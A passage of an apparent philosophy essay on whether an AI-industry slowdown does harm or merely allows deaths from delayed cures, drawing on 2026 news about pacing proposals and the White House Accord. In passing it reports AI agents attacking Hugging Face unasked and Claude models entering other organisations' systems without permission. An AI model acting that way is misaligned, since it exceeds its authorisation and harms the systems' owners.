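What a slowdown limits also matters. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safeguards, rather than cap companies' research computing power, because a block rewards companies for making models safer. A block would also fall mainly on developers whose work is too dangerous for them to legitimately offer as protection, whereas a cap would bind careful and careless companies alike.

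Lifland nevertheless sees more promise in a cap. He supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but thinks the science of risk assessment is not yet good enough for it to avoid contested judgement calls. An agency making such calls would sometimes stop a developer whose work was safe. Its honest belief that the work was dangerous might excuse the mistake, but it would still have removed a protection, as an inspector does when he condemns a sound net and takes it from under a jumper.

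## An industry-wide slowdown: a departure from the normal course or a return to it?

An industry-wide slowdown would not leave a less careful rival to cause the disaster, but people could still die because AI's benefits came late. A critic might say that the slowdown interrupted the normal course of events and so did those people harm. A supporter might answer that the companies had already interrupted it by building AI so fast, and that slowing down restored it.

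No published author seems to have asked which course of events is normal for AI in this sense, so the verdicts below are inferences from what philosophers have written about other cases.

### From the July statement to the White House Accord

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,386 by 19 September. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI.

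The signatories warned that AI's capabilities might soon grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They thought the world might need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but did not say that anyone should use those tools yet.

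Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that the industry must improve models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such cooperation difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that this would not halt training, and that progress would "still seem fast".

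Dario Amodei's essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee resigned and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on X that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). xAI founder Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

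Others disagreed. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted each company to make its own technology safe, and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia thought market forces made new laws unnecessary. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

China's government reacted angrily, partly because Amodei had also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and asked the United States to keep restricting chip sales. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, quote foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Beijing also said the calls came from a "Cold War playbook". In the remarks reported in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts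 toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo asked all parties to develop AI openly and inclusively, but did not say whether China would slow down. His anger at a plan to keep China behind is weak evidence of how China would respond to an offer to slow down on equal terms.

Later that month the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between Trump and six AI companies, followed on 29 September. Mascellino lists its four layers of control: a company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and a board committee oversees everyone. None of these layers limits a company's speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises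 the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and delayed some training, but the developers had still not agreed to a common limit on their pace.

### Four candidates for the normal course

Many people would regard the recent pace of AI progress as normal, and so see a slowdown as the intervention. Investors and patients waiting for a cure might defend this view. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent any technology that is possible. To a fatalist, a slowdown holds back something that was coming anyway.

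Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that technology develops in whatever direction is profitable, which depends partly on regulation. He seems right at least that AI does not advance by itself. If every AI researcher fell asleep, progress would soon stop, so by Donagan's test, continuing to build AI would be the intervention.

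This answer may not last, because the July signatories were worried about AI that does the research itself. A system that kept designing its successors without staff would be like a respirator that runs until someone switches it off, so by Donagan's test, stopping it would be the intervention. But continuing would be the default only because the companies had automated their own work, which is one reason not to rely on the test alone.

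The main trouble with using the recent pace as a baseline is that it keeps changing. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, models have gone from struggling to write a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the leading companies. If progress sped up again in the summer of 2026, a slowdown to that spring's speed would be a departure from the pace of the last few months but a return to the pace before it. Altman uses an even faster baseline, the greatest speed the companies could manage, when he says that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be".

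The pace of AI progress also surprises specialists, so it hardly goes without saying, as a normal presupposition does in Woollard's sense. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who signed the July statement, had worked on evaluating AI's capabilities for three years and still called the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, another signatory at Google, wrote that AI's advances kept surprising her however often she revised her predictions.

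A second possible baseline is the world people lived in before advanced AI. On this baseline, continuing to develop AI is the intervention, and slowing down keeps life closer to what it was. Teachers' and actors' unions and Christian organisations are among the endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which concerns keeping humans in charge of AI. Some of their members might find this baseline natural. They could argue that a few companies are changing how everyone else works and lives, so those companies should have to justify the change, rather than others having to justify resisting it.

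But that world has already gone. A slowdown would leave today's systems in use, and suddenly withdrawing them would take something from people who now depend on them. What counts as normal also advances over time. Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. A hospital that refused him the treatment could hardly have justified this by saying that the treatment did not exist for most of history.

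Supporters of a slowdown would do better to appeal to how societies usually regulate dangerous technology. In the United States, a drug company must convince a regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, an aircraft maker needs approval for its designs, and a nuclear plant needs a licence. On this baseline, building AI without good evidence of its safety is the intervention, and slowing down until the evidence exists is a return to normal. Häggström, who compares the industry to a car speeding through fog, might defend this baseline. OpenAI, which supports mandatory national safety requirements, might accept a milder version.

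The answer, however, depends on which industries AI is compared with. Most software has never needed anyone's permission. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks stay open while supervisors watch them, so these comparisons support inspection more than proof of safety in advance. A critic could add that US federal law did not require certificates for aircraft until more than twenty years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and did not require drug companies to show safety before sale until 1938.

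This history is a good reason not to call prior approval the natural state of things. Still, why societies adopted these rules is more relevant to AI than when they did. They came to demand evidence in advance because accidents were a terrible way to learn, and an accident with AI could kill people who had never used it. The rules would need some adapting, since most of them control what a company sells or operates, and AI can also do harm during testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

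Finally, the normal course might be whatever developers and states have agreed to. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, might defend this baseline, since he praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" when they signed the accord. A company departs from the accord only if it builds without the four layers of control. A slowdown goes beyond the accord without breaking it. Altman's post adds nothing to these terms, because agreeing with Amodei's opinion does not commit OpenAI to a speed. If a treaty limited the speed of development, racing would be the departure from the normal course.

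The weakness in treating an agreed slowdown as the normal course is that the people at risk did not take part in the agreement. If the factory owners along a river agree on how much waste each may dump, the village downstream need not accept that amount as normal. Likewise, patients who had no say in an agreement to slow AI need not accept the slower pace as normal.

The verdicts also depend on the kind of slowdown companies or governments choose. For example, a drug regulator that refused to read any applications would not be following the usual practice for dangerous technology.

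| Baseline | Slowing until there is good evidence of safety | Halting with no way to resume |
|---|---|---|
| The recent pace | A departure | A larger departure |
| The world before advanced AI | A partial return | A closer return, though existing systems remain |
| The usual treatment of dangerous technology | A return | A departure, because no developer could ever qualify |
| What developers and states have agreed | Neither required nor forbidden | Neither required nor forbidden |

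The usual treatment of dangerous technology seems the best of these baselines for judging the dangers that developers impose on others, because companies cannot change it just by working faster. It is less helpful for judging the situation of people who miss out on a benefit, since regulators also make patients wait.

### A drug that arrives a year late

Suppose doctors expect a new AI-discovered cancer drug in 2030. The whole AI industry slows down, the drug arrives in 2031, and a patient it would have cured dies in between. Amodei takes such cases seriously but still wants to slow down. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

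The harmful sequence is the course of the cancer, in which a tumour grows and spreads, her liver fails, and she dies. A long chain connects the slowdown to this sequence. The developers agreed to train their next systems later, so the system that found the drug came a year late. The clinical trials therefore began a year late, and in 2030 the pharmacy did not yet have the drug to give her.

Two absences matter here: the work the developers had not done and the drug the pharmacy did not have. On Woollard's account, the developers did harm only if both are fit to be part of the sequence, because otherwise the sequence has a gap.

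If the critic is right that progress at the recent pace is normal, the developers' failure to do the work is surprising, like an actor's failure to turn up. But the missing drug is a separate absence, and nobody expects a pharmacy to stock a medicine that scientists have not finished developing. The patient also did not own the drug, and no promise, contract or law gave her a claim to it. The gap remains, so the developers merely allowed her to die. McMahan's test leads to the same conclusion, because the protection the developers stopped working on had never taken effect.

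So even on the baseline least favourable to a slowdown, this delay is not a case of doing harm. The critic's argument works only if people can already count on the drug.

A government that imposed the slowdown on an unwilling company, as it might have to with Meta, would be in a weaker position. If the drug had not yet been discovered, the government would resemble the official who closes a factory that would have made nets. But if the drug was finished and the order stopped the company from delivering it to a named patient, the government would be more like the policeman who holds back the firefighter.

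By comparison, if a thief clears a drug from pharmacy shelves and a patient dies, he has done harm by both Woollard's and McMahan's tests, because the pharmacy owned the drug and was offering it to patients like her. If the manufacturer instead stops making the drug, McMahan would probably say that it allows her death, since patients need a continuing supply. For Woollard, the answer depends on whether a contract or law entitles patients to the drug, or whether everyone takes the supply for granted, as people in rich countries do with insulin.

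In 2030, the delayed cancer drug's absence from pharmacies is a background condition. By 2050, people might be so used to having the drug that its absence would seem as strange as a bedroom with no oxygen. A company that suddenly cut off the supply might then do harm.

### What advertising can and cannot create

The critic might reply that the patient did count on the drug. Her doctor had mentioned it, newspapers had given the date, and she had planned her treatment around it. Woollard herself appeals to what people can reasonably expect, and the patient's expectation may have been reasonable.

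But expecting something is different from presupposing it. People talk about a drug's arrival because it is in doubt, and most drugs that enter human trials never reach pharmacies. If this one came late, the patient would be bitterly disappointed, but she would not feel that something had gone wrong with the world, as she would if her room had no air. Quinn's neighbour also expected someone to refuel his furnace, yet the man who failed to do it only let him die.

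Her expectation does not give her a claim either, because a forecast is not a promise or a contract. It could be different if the company had personally assured her that the drug would be ready, and she had turned down another treatment because of that. The company would then owe her something because she had relied on its word. At least, it should have warned her of the delay while she could still choose the other treatment.

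A rule that gave expectations more weight than this would be easy to exploit. Karpf notes that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. If a company's predictions could make its products part of the normal course of events, the company with the most extravagant predictions would have the best argument against a slowdown. Lawmakers would be doing harm by restraining that company, even if they had promised nobody anything, but not by restraining a company that had the same technology and made modest predictions.

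Woollard can exclude some of this by requiring the expectation to be reasonable, since nobody should believe every advertisement. But that requirement doesn't exclude expectations based on an honest forecast by a scientist with good evidence. To expect something can mean to predict it or to hold someone to it. A passenger may expect a train to be late because it always is, and still expect the railway to run it on time. Evidence supports the prediction, but only the second kind of expectation gives the passenger grounds for complaint. Advertising can lead many people to predict something without creating that second kind of expectation.

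Repetition creates a similar problem, and Blair's objection about the fuel-air bombs can be applied here to an industry. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. If such break-ins happened every week, nobody would be surprised by another. But the company responsible would still do harm, because a break-in is a positive fact, and positive facts can be part of a sequence however common they are.

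Repetition can more easily change whether an absence counts as doing harm. Suppose AI companies always warn hospitals when they find a fault in a rival's system. If one company keeps quiet and a patient dies, its silence is surprising enough that it might count as doing harm. But if the other companies also stop giving warnings, after a few years nobody expects one, and a company that keeps quiet merely allows the death. The industry then does fewer harms because its behavior has become worse.

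AI companies could use the same trick with the pace of development. If they doubled their speed for two years, they could then describe a return to the old speed as an intervention. Any account that allows this makes it too easy for companies to manufacture a normal course of events.

### Reading "normal" by norms

These problems would largely disappear if "normal" meant what ought to happen. A company does not gain the right to sell a dangerous product by advertising it heavily, and negligence is not acceptable just because it is universal. On this reading, developers depart from the normal course when they build systems without the care they ought to take, and a slowdown that gives them time for that care is a return to that course.

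An obvious objection is that defining the normal course by what companies ought to do assumes the moral verdict. Someone who calls a slowdown a return to normal because companies ought to slow down has decided the moral question before classifying the slowdown. An opponent can do the same by insisting that companies ought to hurry the cancer drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point that defining killing as worse than letting die settles the moral question, but only trivially.

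The complaint is fatal if the norm is simply that companies ought to slow down. It is less damaging if people can identify the norm without first deciding about AI. Laws are one example, since a lawyer can find out whether a company needs a licence to train a model without having a view on whether it should. Another is the widely accepted rule that nobody may expose strangers to serious danger without their consent or good evidence that the danger is small. That rule long predates AI and applies to people who store explosives or build dams.

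Such a rule does not settle the argument about a slowdown. Zuckerberg could accept it and say that each company already gathers enough evidence, while Amodei could say that the companies need more time to gather it. They would then disagree about how dangerous the systems are and what would show them to be safe, which is the right disagreement. The rule covers only the dangers that developers create. It does not require anyone to invent a cancer drug by 2030, so the developers would still have allowed the patient's death rather than caused it.

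Defining "normal" by norms still cannot be the whole test for doing harm, since the justified bomber kills the invaders even though no norm forbids it. The definition works better for deciding which missing precautions count against a developer, because the alternative there is to judge by what the industry usually does.

The norms for AI are also still forming. The July signatories' request for tools to pace AI could begin the kind of negotiation over new conventions that Woollard suggests for driverless cars. If developers had a convention of waiting for outside evaluators before training the next model, it would be easier to say that a developer who didn't wait had departed from the normal course. But nobody can appeal to that convention until others accept it.

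### Is holding back a neutral default?

A supporter of the slowdown might try to avoid baselines by saying that a company that holds back does nothing, and that someone who does nothing harms nobody. This reasoning could lead to the conclusion of Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill's paralysis argument, that we should do as little as possible because almost anything we do will indirectly harm someone.

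A woman drives to the shops. She slightly changes the traffic, which changes when other people get home, and eventually which children they conceive. Those children and their descendants will live different lives from the people who would otherwise have existed, and some of them will cause fatal accidents. As far as the woman can tell, her drive will prevent about as many deaths as it brings about. But if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, the deaths she brings about should count for more than the deaths she prevents, and she should have stayed at home. Nearly everything else she might do has similar effects, so the doctrine seems to require her to do as little as possible.

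Mogensen and MacAskill consider this absurd and present it as a problem for people who accept the doctrine. They think the most promising solution is to accept very demanding duties to benefit people in the distant future.

Their argument doesn't support a slowdown, because people would still be active during one. Engineers who stop training models take other jobs and drive to different offices, while officials negotiate agreements and inspectors fly between data centres. These activities change which people will exist just as surely as training a model does. If unforeseeable consequences count against continuing, they count equally against slowing down.

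Charlotte Franziska Unruh's reply, which depends on whether behaviour raises anyone's risk of harm as judged beforehand, gives better guidance. As far as anyone can tell in advance, the woman's drive is as likely to spare a future person as to hurt him, so its remote effects give her no reason to stay home. Releasing an AI system with a known dangerous fault is different, because it foreseeably puts people at greater risk.

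The delayed drug is an awkward case for this reply because the delay is also foreseeable. In 2030 the patient is more likely to die than if the drug had come on time, but no more likely than if nobody had built the AI system that found it. Whether the slowdown increased her risk depends on which of these alternatives we compare it with, so the reply doesn't avoid the dispute about baselines.

The answer for this patient, though, does not depend on that dispute. The developers allowed her death even if they raised her risk, because they are connected with it only through a drug that did not yet exist. A raised risk helps to decide when the constraint against doing harm applies, but it does not turn withholding help into doing harm. A surgeon who goes home at the end of her shift, for example, leaves the patients in the waiting room at greater risk than if she had operated all night, but she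 does not harm them.

Developers who hold back still need a good enough reason to let patients die. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's delay in cures leads to 8 million deaths and that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. A slowdown that reduced the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would save as many lives, on average, as were lost to the delay. If the slowdown only allows those 8 million deaths, a somewhat larger reduction might be enough to justify it. If it instead does harm to those people, and doing harm requires saving at least ten lives for each one lost (a ratio that is not part of the doctrine itself), the slowdown would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least a full percentage point.
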